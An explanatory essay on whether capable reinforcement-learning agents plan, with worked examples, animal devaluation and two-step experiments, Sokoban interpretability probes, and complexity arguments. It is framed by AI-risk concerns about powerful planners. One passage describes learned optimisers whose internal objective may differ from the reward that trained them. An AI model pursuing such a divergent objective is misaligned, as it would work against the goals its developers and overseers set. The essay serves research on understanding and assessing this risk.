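# Planning and search in capable reinforcement-learning agents: whether they arise, and what they add to risk

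## Policies, habits and plans in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called the *agent*, takes actions in an *environment*, such as a board game, a robot's surroundings or a computer desktop. After each action it receives a number, the *reward*, that scores what just happened, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The agent is not shown the right action, as it would be if it were learning from labelled examples. Developers have used the method to build programs that play Go and chess at superhuman strength, and now use it to train language models for long tasks.

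An agent trained this way can act from *habit*, giving a learned response without considering the outcome at the time, as a commuter turns left at a familiar junction. It can also *plan*, which means forming possible courses of action, predicting their consequences and comparing them before it acts. The difference matters to AI safety because several well-known arguments about dangerous AI concern planners, systems that look for whatever route best reaches their goal, including routes their designers never considered. How far those arguments apply to a given agent depends partly on how it chooses its actions.

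### The parts of an agent

At any moment the environment is in some *state*, such as the position of all the pieces on a chessboard. The agent often observes only part of the state. Its *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. The term covers any method of choosing actions, including planning, so a policy can be a lookup table, a neural network or a procedure that calculates for an hour.

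Each reward applies only to the current step, and a good action may bring no reward until much later. A chess player who gives up a queen to force checkmate loses material now but wins the game later. Agents therefore commonly learn a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or an action. Most formulations discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

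A *world model* is whatever lets an agent predict how its actions change the environment. In chess, the rules are enough, but a robot usually has to learn its model from experience. *Model-based* training uses a world model to improve the agent's behaviour, whereas *model-free* training adjusts the policy or value function directly from the rewards the agent receives. "Model-free" describes what the designers supplied, and a network trained this way may still develop its own world model, or even a planning procedure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the field's usual definition of planning requires the agent to consult an explicit model. That definition excludes any planning that a model-free network learns to do without one.

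### Two rooms, one of which goes bad

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Left leads to a room with a reward of 10, and Right to a room with a reward of 6. After collecting its reward, the agent returns to the fork and chooses again. It has learned both values correctly, so it goes Left. Then the reward in the left room drops to −5. An engineer updates the agent's world model but not its stored values.

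A planner uses the model to predict −5 for Left and 6 for Right, so it goes Right on the next trip without needing a bad experience first.

An agent that acts on stored values still has 10 against Left and 6 against Right. It goes Left, receives −5, and corrects the stored value by a fraction of the error:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

Here $Q$ is the stored value of the action, $r$ is the reward just received and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, set to 0.1 in this example. Each trip ends when the agent enters a room, so the formula has no term for later rewards. The first bad trip lowers the value of Left from 10 to 10 + 0.1 × (−5 − 10) = 8.5. That is still more than 6, so the agent goes Left again.

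| Trip after the change | Stored value of Left | Stored value of Right | Agent using stored values | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | Left, −5 | Right, 6 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 6 | Left, −5 | Right, 6 |
| 3 | 7.15 | 6 | Left, −5 | Right, 6 |
| 4 | 5.94 | 6 | Right, 6 | Right, 6 |

Over the four trips the planner collects 24 and the other agent −9. The length of the delay depends on the learning rate. At 0.5, a single bad trip would lower Left's stored value to 2.5 and the agent would stop going Left, while at 0.01 it would need 31 bad trips. Designers cannot simply set a high rate, because rewards vary by chance in most environments and a fast learner may abandon a good room after one unlucky visit. If the developers freeze the stored values when they release the agent, it stops learning and keeps going Left forever.

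The planner switched quickly because the engineer had corrected its model. With an uncorrected model, it would have predicted 10 for Left and gone there too, though one visit could have been enough to correct the entry. An underestimate can last much longer. If the reward in the right room had risen to 20 and nobody had updated the model, neither agent would have had a reason to check that room, unless its designers had built in some tendency to explore.

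Planning also takes computation at every decision. At this fork, the planner has to make two predictions. If each room led to a further fork, a planner that compared every route would have 1,024 to consider through ten forks and more than a million through twenty, and it would have to start again at the next decision. An agent with stored values only has to look up two numbers, however long the routes are. But it needs many trips to learn the numbers 10 and 6, and it wastes trips when they go out of date. Psychologists make a similar distinction between habitual and goal-directed behaviour in animals, and one of their tests is to change how much an outcome is worth, as in this example.

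### Planning on the spot and planning in advance

An agent can also use a world model before it has to make a decision. Suppose the agent with stored values has access to the corrected model between trips. It simulates going Left, gets −5 from the model and applies the usual update. Three simulated trips lower the stored value of Left to 5.94, which is below the value of Right, so the agent goes Right when it next reaches the fork. It has never entered the changed room, and at the fork it only compares two stored values, without predicting anything.

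Researchers call this *background planning*. *Decision-time planning* starts when the agent meets a situation and ends in an action, and only this kind is planning in the strict sense given above. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a computation that outputs a single action for the current state. The agent usually discards the estimates it made along the way. Background planning improves a stored value function across many states, not only the current one.

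*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives three examples of background planning: Dyna, a design from 1991 that learns from simulated experience as the agent in the two-room example does; MBPO, which keeps its simulated runs short to limit the effect of model errors; and Dreamer, which trains its policy on imagined sequences of events. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names MuZero and PlaNet as decision-time planners, since both learn a model and then use it to select actions. Calling an agent "model-based" therefore does not settle whether it plans once it is in use, because a policy trained in the manner of Dreamer can run with no planning at all.

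A decision-time planner can learn its model from data that contain no rewards and then optimise any reward function it is later given, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but it is much slower. Errors in its model also affect every new decision, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes. Background planning gives fast responses, but they are only as current as the last round of simulated practice.

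Which kind of planning performs better is less obvious than the two-room example suggests. Alver and Precup first compared simple, classical versions of each. Their decision-time planner simulated each available action, continued each run with an existing policy, and took the action with the best result, which amounts to one step of improvement on that policy. Their background planner kept updating until it had found the best policy for the whole model. If the model ranks the two resulting policies in the same order as their real performance, the background planner's policy does at least as well in the real environment. If the model reverses the order, that policy does no better and may do worse, because it was optimised further against an inaccurate model.

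In Alver and Precup's experiments, the classical background planner outperformed the classical decision-time planner, but with modern versions the decision-time planner did as well or better, both when the agent had to learn its model as it went and when it had to transfer what it had learned to new tasks. They attribute the modern result partly to the decision-time planner's ability to improve on its earlier policy at test time. They call the experiments illustrative and studied environments that demand fast responses, so the results don't establish which kind of planner is better in general. The results do show that the gain from planning depends on the quality of the model and on what the agent has already stored.

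### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge put the contrast in more general terms in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay that came out of work at Conjecture, an AI safety company. *Direct optimisation* computes a solution to the situation at hand when that situation arises. *Amortised optimisation* learns a mapping from situations to solutions over many examples and afterwards just applies the mapping. The term recalls accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a machine over the years in which it uses it. Write $s$ for the situation, $a$ for an action and $U(s,a)$ for the predicted worth of taking that action there. Applied to the choice of actions, the two methods are

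$$\text{direct: } a = \arg\max_{a'} U(s,a') \qquad\qquad \text{amortised: } a = f_\phi(s)$$

The expression on the left means "the action with the highest predicted worth", and the agent has to find this action again for each $s$. On the right, $f_\phi$ is a trained network whose parameters $\phi$ already hold the results of earlier computation, so running it once takes little more. If training takes 1,000,000 units of computation, a trained response takes 1 and a plan takes 1,001, then the two approaches break even at 1,000 decisions, and amortisation uses less computation in total after that. For an agent that will make only ten decisions, planning uses less.

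Millidge illustrates the difference with chess. A program that searches through possible moves needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, whereas an amortised player would have to see millions of games. With unlimited computation, the direct optimiser would find the best solution, while the amortised one would arrive at the best possible summary of the solutions in its data, which may not include the best one. He also infers that the two differ in safety, because a direct optimiser with enough computation can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortised agent will tend to stay near it and fail mainly by generalising badly. This argument rests on how the methods work, without experimental evidence. Millidge himself raises an exception, which is that training for an amortised policy might produce a direct optimiser inside the network, called a *learned optimiser*.

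His essay also pairs model-free methods with amortised optimisation and model-based methods with direct optimisation. This pairing is convenient but too simple, because background planning uses a model to produce an amortised policy.

Most systems that plan also rely on stored responses. In AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human Go players, a trained network suggests promising moves and estimates the value of positions, and a tree search uses both to examine possible continuations. Its successor AlphaZero combined a network and search in much the same way, and *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) builds on that design. In the paper's system, the network alone gives a fast but imperfect first guess, and the search simulates what would follow, mostly for the actions the network rates highly. More simulations give better actions but take longer, so another learned component sets how long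 to search.

Training can then move the results of search back into the network. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) reports on an agent that learned from targets improved by search. The agent obtained high reward with search switched off, and switching it on added only a modest amount. *LePlanner* (2026) compares an amortised planner with a search planner that uses the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them. On PushT, a task of pushing an object into position, the search planner's success rate rose from 34% to 90% when it carried out five blocks of actions before replanning instead of one. The amortised planner's rate varied only between 94% and 88%. At its best setting, the search planner succeeded almost as often as the amortised one. According to the paper, the main difference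 between them is how much computation each decision takes.

Some agents learn when planning is worthwhile. In *When to Plan* (2026), the experimenters trained a reactive policy, or habit, to imitate a planner's behaviour on familiar tasks, then trained a second policy to choose between the habit and the planner. They counted each planning step as taking 50% more time than a reactive one. If planning adds almost no time, the best choice is always to plan, and if it adds a great deal, planning is worthwhile only in the most unfamiliar situations. The planner had an accurate world model from the start, so the experiments account for the time planning takes but not the risk of planning from a wrong prediction. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language-model agents, which plan by using *test-time compute*, meaning computation on a decision after training has ended. The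 drawbacks it considers include the instability an agent can cause itself by replanning too often.

### Three questions about planning

Because an agent can mix habits with planning, "Is this agent a planner?" is too blunt a question. We can instead ask whether training for high reward on varied tasks forces an agent to plan, or whether a rich enough set of habits could earn the same reward. Mathematics can settle parts of this question.

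Whether a deployed agent plans is an empirical question about that particular system. An agent may be able to plan but seldom do so because habits take less computation. It may also plan even though its task did not require it.

Only some risks depend on planning. An agent that keeps going Left after the left room has become dangerous does harm without any plan, and better planning might have prevented it. An agent that gets round a new lock on the door has either compared possible routes or met enough locks in training to respond from habit. Both kinds of agent get past this lock, but only the one that compares routes can be expected to cope with a lock unlike any it has met before.

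## What counts as planning, and how to test for it

Watching an agent get past one lock doesn't show whether it compared routes or relied on a habit learned from the same lock in training. To tell these apart, researchers need a definition of planning that excludes such habits and a test that an agent relying on them would fail. They have proposed several definitions and tests, but the definitions disagree about some important cases, and agents can pass the best-known tests without planning.

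### Four definitions

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through a set of options for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The options may be plans, but they may also be outputs, strategies or whole policies. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A trained network that does search in this way is the learned optimiser of the previous section, and its internal objective may differ from the reward that shaped it. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to pursue a coherent objective, though they concede in a footnote that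 search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Selection vs Control* that this definition covers only one of two kinds of optimisation. In *selection*, a process constructs candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs one, so a bad candidate wastes only the effort of checking it. In *control*, a system gets only one path through the world, so every step counts. Thermostats and heat-seeking missiles are both controllers. The missile may use a simple world model to track its target, but as Demski imagines it, it calculates its course from a formula without trying out alternatives. A chess program does both. It uses selection to choose each move from a great many simulated ones, and control to play the real game, where it can't take a move back.

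Demski does not formally define selection and control, and he suspects the terms may describe two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. The distinction still helps describe planning as selection carried out inside a controller. The agent evaluates possible courses of action in its model of the world, and only the one it carries out is tested in the world itself. Controllers that do not search can also be powerful, and Demski thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere before search appears.

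Some AI safety researchers use *search* more broadly, for any general method that takes in a problem from a wide class and returns a solution. They consider listing options and scoring each one the crudest way to search. People working on a hard problem score few complete solutions and spend most of their effort on subproblems, analogies and abstractions. Critics say this definition is too broad. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a textbook procedure for solving simultaneous equations, reaches the answer without considering any wrong ones, and it seems odd to call that search. Two people can agree on how AlphaZero's network works with its tree search switched off and still disagree about whether the network searches. The broad sense is useful for asking what a system can solve but less useful for asking how it produced a particular action, so *search* keeps its narrow sense here of generating several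 candidates, evaluating them and keeping the best.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* defines planning for trained networks whose designers supplied neither a world model nor a search procedure. Under this definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Classical AI and neuroscience use similar definitions. In classical AI, planning means looking for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, and in neuroscience it means selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Unlike the usual definition in reinforcement learning, the paper's definition lets the agent predict consequences by any method it learned in training.

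A system can be both a planner in this sense and an optimiser in Hubinger's sense, but the two categories are not the same. A program that searches for the curve that best fits some data is an optimiser, but it doesn't choose a course of action. A network might plan without clearly being an optimiser if it evaluated plans using preferences spread across millions of parameters, with no objective that anyone could identify.

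### What the working definition leaves vague

The three conditions make the best working definition for trained agents, because an experimenter can look for each one and none depends on what the designers built in. From here on, *planning* means that an agent meets all three when it makes a decision.

It is unclear what form a plan has to take. The paper describes plans as sequences of possible future actions, but its agent, which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, did not seem to store an ordered list such as "left, left, up, right". The experimenters could read something more like a map from its network, showing for each square whether the agent would step there again and from which direction. A map of intended routes should count as a plan, though a definition that required an ordered list would exclude it.

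"Evaluate" has a strict meaning here: an agent must compare plans, and predicting a bad outcome must be able to change what it does. An agent that forms one plan and always carries it out has done look-ahead, meaning that it represents future steps and uses them to choose the present one, but it has not planned. Comparing two complete plans would count as planning. Repairing a single plan after predicting a dead end would also count, since the agent then prefers the new version to the old.

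"Predict" is an even looser term, and here it has to mean predicting *what* will happen, not only how good it will be. In the earlier two-room example, the number 10 stored for the left room is in a sense a prediction of what going Left will bring. If that were enough, every agent with a value function would be a planner, and the word "planner" would be useless.

The definition also sets no minimum number of options or steps. An agent that compares two actions one step ahead barely qualifies and has little in common with a program that examines thousands of continuations. Planning comes in degrees, so saying only that an agent plans can obscure how little planning it does.

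### Changing what an outcome is worth

Psychologists faced the same problem with animals, whose internal workings were even harder to inspect. Their standard solution is *outcome devaluation*. The experimenter trains an animal to work for a reward, makes the reward less attractive, and then observes whether the animal still works.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then used illness to give one group an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the control group an aversion to the free food. In a final test, the rats could press the lever but received no food of either kind. The first group pressed less than the controls.

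The argument depends on withholding food in the final stage. If the lever had still delivered food, the rats could have learned from new experience that pressing it now brought something unpleasant, just as the habitual agent in the two-room example eventually learned to avoid the left room. The control group matters too, because illness might make any rat sluggish. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and Adams and Dickinson later confirmed that the two aversions were comparably strong.

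Later experiments found that the result depends on how much training the animal has had. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters lowered a food's value by letting the mice eat their fill of it for 45 minutes before the test. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned by pressing than after filling up on another flavour. Under some conditions, long training removes this effect, and the animal keeps working for a reward it no longer wants. An animal can therefore plan an action early in training and later perform it from habit, so a devaluation test shows only how the animal was choosing at the time.

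A common explanation is that the brain has two controllers that learn at the same time. One learns a model of the task and evaluates actions by mental simulation, while the other strengthens actions that turned out better than expected. In one version of this account, the controller with the less uncertain estimates directs behaviour. This favours simulation early in training or when payoffs keep changing, and the second controller's stored values after long practice in a stable setting.

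### The two-step task

Devaluation gives only one reading per animal, since the experimenter can spoil the food only once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task that repeats the test on every trial. A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to one coloured screen, *a*, on 70% of trials and to another, *b*, on the other 30%. For symbol B the percentages are reversed. The screen that appears offers two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly throughout the experiment, so the participant has to keep learning.

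The informative trials are the ones where something unusual happens. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands on screen *b* by a rare transition, and wins. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. A planner reasons that screen *b* now looks better, and B is the symbol that usually leads there. If both screens previously seemed to pay half the time, and the win raises the estimate for *b* to 0.6, a planner values the symbols at

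$$A: 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53 \qquad\qquad B: 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

and switches to B. After a common transition, a win makes the habit learner and the planner alike more likely to repeat the choice. The mark of planning is therefore a *crossover*, where a reward encourages repetition after a common transition and discourages it after a rare one.

Seventeen people completed about 200 trials each. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice whatever the transition, but their choices also showed the crossover. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies, the median participant gave 61% of the weight to habit values and 39% to planned ones. Individuals varied a good deal. Ten of the seventeen showed the crossover in their own data, and seven of those ten also showed the habit effect.

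In brain scans, the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to habit learning, carried signals that reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched each person's choices. Daw and colleagues took this as a challenge to the idea of a separate habit learner. The behaviour may still mix two strategies, but the brain seems to combine them more closely than the two-controller account implies.

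### How an agent can pass without planning

An agent can survive devaluation with a table. For each action, it stores how often it expects to visit every later state, counting distant visits for less. Researchers call this table a *successor representation*. To value an action, the agent multiplies each expected number of visits by the state's current reward and adds up the results:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

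Here $M(s,a,s')$ is the stored count for state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s')$ is the reward in $s'$. Suppose the count for the pellet room after pressing the lever is 0.9, and pellets are the only source of reward. If the reward for pellets falls from 10 to −5, the value of pressing the lever immediately falls from 9 to −4.5, and the agent stops pressing it. The agent passes the test without working through any sequence of actions.

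An experimenter can expose such an agent by changing where actions lead instead of what the outcomes are worth. If the lever now opens the door to another room, and the agent has seen the new wiring but never used it, a planner can work out the result, but an agent relying on stored counts will still predict the pellets. When there is only one step to consider, the difference almost disappears, because a table showing that A leads to *a* 70% of the time is both a successor representation and a good one-step model.

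The two-step task has its own weaknesses, which Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* by simulating agents whose inner workings they knew. One weakness is that planning earns no more reward than habit in the original task, because the outcomes are so noisy that knowing the task's structure doesn't help. An optimised planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple habit learner on 55.8%, against 50% for choosing at random throughout. Training an artificial agent for reward on this task would therefore not favour planning, and the agent's score would not show whether it had learned to plan.

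Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a simpler version with sharper differences between good and bad choices. The planner won 64.9% of trials and the habit learner won 59.4%. But the habit learner now showed the crossover too, even though its learning rule ignored transitions. This happened because, when the agent already strongly preferred the better symbol, it usually reached the better screen by a common transition and won, or reached the worse one by a rare transition and lost. It then repeated its choice because of that existing preference. Anyone comparing one trial with the next would mistake this for planning. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was the better one prevents this mistake.

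No such correction catches an agent that treats the last trial as a cue. This agent learns by ordinary model-free methods which symbol does best after each combination of screen and result, and ends up with four fixed rules:

| Screen on the last trial | Rewarded? | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Yes | A |
| *a* | No | B |
| *b* | Yes | B |
| *b* | No | A |

If it chose A, landed on *b* by a rare transition and won, the third rule makes it choose B next, as a planner would. It produces the whole crossover without predicting where either symbol leads. Akam and colleagues describe another agent whose choices look even more like a planner's. It keeps a running estimate of which screen currently gives more reward and has a fixed response for each case. Both agents get more reward than the simple habit learner, so ordinary reward favors learning these strategies, in animals or networks, particularly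 over long training.

One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. An agent following the four rules then goes to the wrong screen, while a planner can update its model and adjust its choices. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* introduced such reversals partly for this reason. The version used in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* signals each reversal with an explicit cue, so an agent with enough practice could in principle still rely on habit by learning eight rules, four for each setting of the cue. Reversals make habits harder to acquire, but they cannot rule out a habit that covers every condition the experimenter uses.

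Recurrent networks raise a similar difficulty. They carry activity forward from one moment to the next, so they can adjust to events even after developers freeze their parameters. Researchers have trained such networks by model-free reinforcement learning and found that, with parameters frozen, they keep learning within a task and can behave like model-based learners, showing the crossover. Because the parameters are frozen, the training algorithm can't be making these adjustments. But the network's choices alone don't show whether it simulates outcomes or has learned to keep a running estimate of the better screen in its activity, as Akam's agent does.

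### Looking inside the agent

Experimenters can pause an artificial agent, read every activation and alter whatever they like, which they can't do with a rat. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* combines three tests that use this access. The agent plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable.

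The mildest test gives the agent more time to compute before it acts. The experimenters made it stand still for up to five steps before its first move, while its network kept computing for three rounds per step. An agent that looks up its response gains nothing from waiting because the stored response doesn't change, whereas a planner can use the time to extend or correct its plan. This agent solved more puzzles after waiting, which fits planning but doesn't establish it. Some networks need several rounds just to pass information across the board, so they would benefit from a delay without comparing any options. The test can also miss a planner if the puzzle is so easy that the agent finishes planning before the extra time begins.

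Decoding goes further. The experimenters guess what a plan would be about, such as the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square, and train a *linear probe* to read it from the network. A probe is a very simple classifier. It takes the activations $g$ and gives each possible answer $k$ a score

$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

where $w_k$ is a list of weights learned for that answer. Simplicity is the point here, because a powerful classifier could solve the puzzle by itself and seem to find a plan that the agent never made. The smallest probes in the Sokoban study had 160 parameters, and the experimenters compared them with probes that saw only the raw board. If both had done equally well, the agent's activations would have added nothing.

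Decoding has two limits. A failed probe is evidence only against the particular form of plan that the experimenters looked for. One proposal for the video game Breakout, where a bouncing ball knocks bricks out of a wall, is to look for the bricks that the agent will remove over its next ten hits, but an agent could plan around something nobody thinks of. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the agent uses it, just as a driver's posture may reveal the next turn without causing it.

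The remaining test is to change the plan and see whether behaviour follows. The experimenters add the probe's weights to the activations,

$$g' = g + w_k$$

which pushes the network towards representing answer $k$. In puzzles with a short and a long route, they marked the short route as one the agent would never take and marked the start of the long one with the appropriate direction. They counted a success only if the agent went the long way and still solved the puzzle, and they repeated everything with random weights of similar size, because any large disturbance can change what a network does. This is good evidence that the plan influences action. The most convincing changes concern a distant square and alter the agent's move now. Adding a "left" signal just before the agent goes left may only trigger the movement itself.

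These tests cover the three conditions unevenly. Decoding provides evidence on whether the agent forms plans, and intervention on whether it acts on them. Evidence that it evaluates plans came mainly from cases where a decoded plan ran into an obstacle and the agent replaced it with a longer route that worked. The paper calls this evidence qualitative. An agent that extends paths by a fixed rule and happens to correct them might look much the same, so a claim of planning is easiest to challenge on evaluation.

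### Four hard cases

A thermostat does not plan. It compares the temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off, without representing any course of action or predicting what the heating will do. A heating controller would meet all three conditions for planning if it simulated several start times, predicted the temperature at 7 a.m. under each, and chose the cheapest one that reached 20 degrees.

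Suppose someone runs a strong planner in every situation it could meet and records each move in a table, and an agent then acts by looking up the entries. The agent does not plan, because the planning was done when the table was made and the agent only reuses the results, which is called amortised computation. In the recorded situations it behaves exactly as the planner does, so no behavioural test confined to them can distinguish the two. Even the devaluation test fails if the table has entries for devalued food. Internal tests can distinguish them, because extra time doesn't change the agent's moves, there is no intermediate plan to decode, and changing one entry changes only one move. A definition based only on behaviour would have to count the table as a planner, which is a good reason to prefer a definition based on how the agent reaches its decision.

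A network trained to copy a search is harder to judge, because the training method doesn't settle what the network learned. For example, AlphaZero's training pushes its network's suggestions towards the results of a tree search. The network may have learned to recognise the kinds of position in which the search prefers a certain move, or it may have learned to carry out part of the search itself. It is sensible to treat planning in such a network as unproven until internal tests find plans that the network evaluates and acts on. Strong play is not enough evidence, as the table shows, and neither is having been trained to copy a search.

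Finally, a language model asked how to change a car tyre may recite the familiar steps of loosening the nuts, raising the car and swapping the wheel. Recitation alone isn't planning, even though the output is a plan. If the model then controls a robot that follows the text, the plan influences action, but the model still hasn't evaluated it. A fair test is to tell the model that the car is on a slope and has no jack, and see whether it predicts that the usual steps will fail and finds others that would work. A good answer is only weak evidence of planning if the training data describes the same problem many times. An unfamiliar problem gives stronger evidence, and internal tests can then check whether the model considered the alternatives before it answered.

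## Could a fixed policy do everything a planner does?

A table of a strong planner's recorded moves acts exactly as the planner would in every situation it covers, without doing any planning. If such a table could cover every situation, no task would require an agent to plan. For a wide class of tasks, a perfect table exists in principle. It is much less clear whether an agent could store that table or learn something smaller that works as well.

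### A perfect table always exists

Theorists describe a reinforcement-learning task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything from the past that still matters. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) states the standard result that some policy achieves the highest possible value in every state at every step.

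Working backwards shows why. On the last step, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward, so we write down that action and its reward. On the step before, we add each action's immediate reward to the value already recorded for the state it leads to (or the average, if chance is involved), and again write down the best. By the time we reach the first step, the table holds a best action for every state and step. In a task that goes on indefinitely with discounted rewards, the best values satisfy

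$$V^*(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(f(s,a)) \,\big]$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The table then needs only one entry per state, the action that gives this maximum.

The agent only has to look up these entries, so no finite task of this kind requires planning at the moment of decision.

The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that the task stays the same. A table can still work without these assumptions, but it has to be larger. In the two-room example, the agent with stored values failed because the reward in the left room changed. If the agent could see the current rewards, its table could have a separate entry for each combination of them. With 16 possible rewards per room, the fork would need 256 entries instead of one. An agent that sees only part of the state may need a separate entry for each history of observations.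 With ten possible observations per step, there are $10^{20}$ different histories of 20 steps.

### Counting the entries in Sokoban

Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the previous section, shows how quickly tables get out of hand. Take one layout with 40 open squares and four boxes. The boxes can occupy 91,390 different sets of squares, and the player can stand on any of the 36 squares left over:

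$$\binom{40}{4} \times 36 = 91{,}390 \times 36 = 3{,}290{,}040$$

The player has four possible moves, so each entry takes two bits and the whole table takes less than a megabyte. An agent doesn't need to plan for this one layout.

A different layout needs a different table. On an 8×8 board, 24 walls leave 40 open squares, and the number of ways to place the walls is

$$\binom{64}{24} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{17}$$

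Even if each layout had only one arrangement of targets, the tables for all of them would take about $2 \times 10^{23}$ bytes. Many of these layouts are unplayable because the walls cut the board into separate pockets, but even if only one in a million were playable, 250 billion would remain. An agent that trained on a billion different layouts would have seen one in 250 million of the full set, so almost every board it saw afterwards would be new.

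This rules out a lookup table, but not a compact set of general rules. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there on every board, and a network can learn that once instead of storing it millions of times. How well a fixed policy can match a planner therefore depends on how much of good play such rules can capture.

### What the difficulty of Sokoban proves

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) analyzes how large a network must be to act well with any number of objects. It covers networks that reuse the same parameters for every object. Their size is measured by *depth*, the number of layers, and *breadth*, roughly how many objects the network has to relate at once. Blocks World, a standard problem about stacking blocks, needs only a fixed breadth. To clear a block, the agent first clears whatever is on top of it, and that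 rule works for a tower of any height. But the depth must grow with the tower, because the network has to apply the rule once for each block. In Sokoban, both depth and breadth must grow with the number of objects.

Mao and colleagues trained networks of different depths on small problems and tested them on larger ones. In a task of moving goods by truck, a three-layer network solved every problem with 10 cities, but only 30% with 30 cities and 23% with 50. A network whose depth grew with the number of cities solved them all. In Blocks World, both kinds of network always succeeded, because putting free blocks on the table at random eventually leads to a solution. But with 50 blocks, the fixed-depth network took 15.7 moves on average and the deeper one 3.5. Whether a simple policy is good enough therefore depends partly on how many extra moves are acceptable.

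A more general argument comes from complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with unlimited time and a *polynomial* amount of memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is *PSPACE-complete*, which means that it belongs to this class and that every other problem in the class can be translated efficiently into a Sokoban board. A fast method for all Sokoban boards would thus solve all of those problems quickly, and specialists believe that no such method exists. They therefore also believe that no family of networks of polynomial size can play every board correctly as boards grow. Running the network again for each move doesn't remove the difficulty. One wrong push can make a board unsolvable, so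 even the first push may depend on the whole puzzle.

This argument supports planning less than it appears to. It concerns the hardest boards, including ones that could be built to encode a hard logic problem, and ordinary boards may be far easier. It also concerns how the required computation grows with board size. There are finitely many 8×8 boards, so some network plays all of them perfectly, and the theorem does not specify how large that network must be. The same limit applies to planners, because if the specialists are right, a planner restricted to polynomial time cannot solve every board as boards grow either. More computation helps on the hardest boards, but the theorem does not establish what form that computation must take.

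*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) gives an example of a task that needs a lot of computation but no search. The state is a number between 0 and 1. One action doubles it and drops the whole-number part. The other does the same and then adds $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The agent earns about 1 whenever the state is at least one half, meaning its first binary digit is 1. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so the current action decides a digit that affects the reward $H$ steps later.

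The best policy is to check binary digit $H+1$ of the state and take the second action if it is 0. With $H = 4$ and a state of 0.6875, or 0.10110 in binary, the fifth digit is 0, so the agent takes the second action. As the state increases from 0 to 1, the right action alternates over $2^{H+1}$ intervals, which is more than two million when $H$ is 20. Dong and colleagues prove that no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can earn 92% of the best reward as $H$ grows.

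A planner that has the simple rules of this task can do well, but so can a procedure that never compares two courses of action. The procedure doubles the number $H$ times, dropping the whole-number part each time, and checks whether the result is at least one half. For 0.6875 and $H = 4$, the doublings give 0.375, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, so the fifth binary digit is 0. The procedure needs many steps in sequence, which a deeper network could provide.

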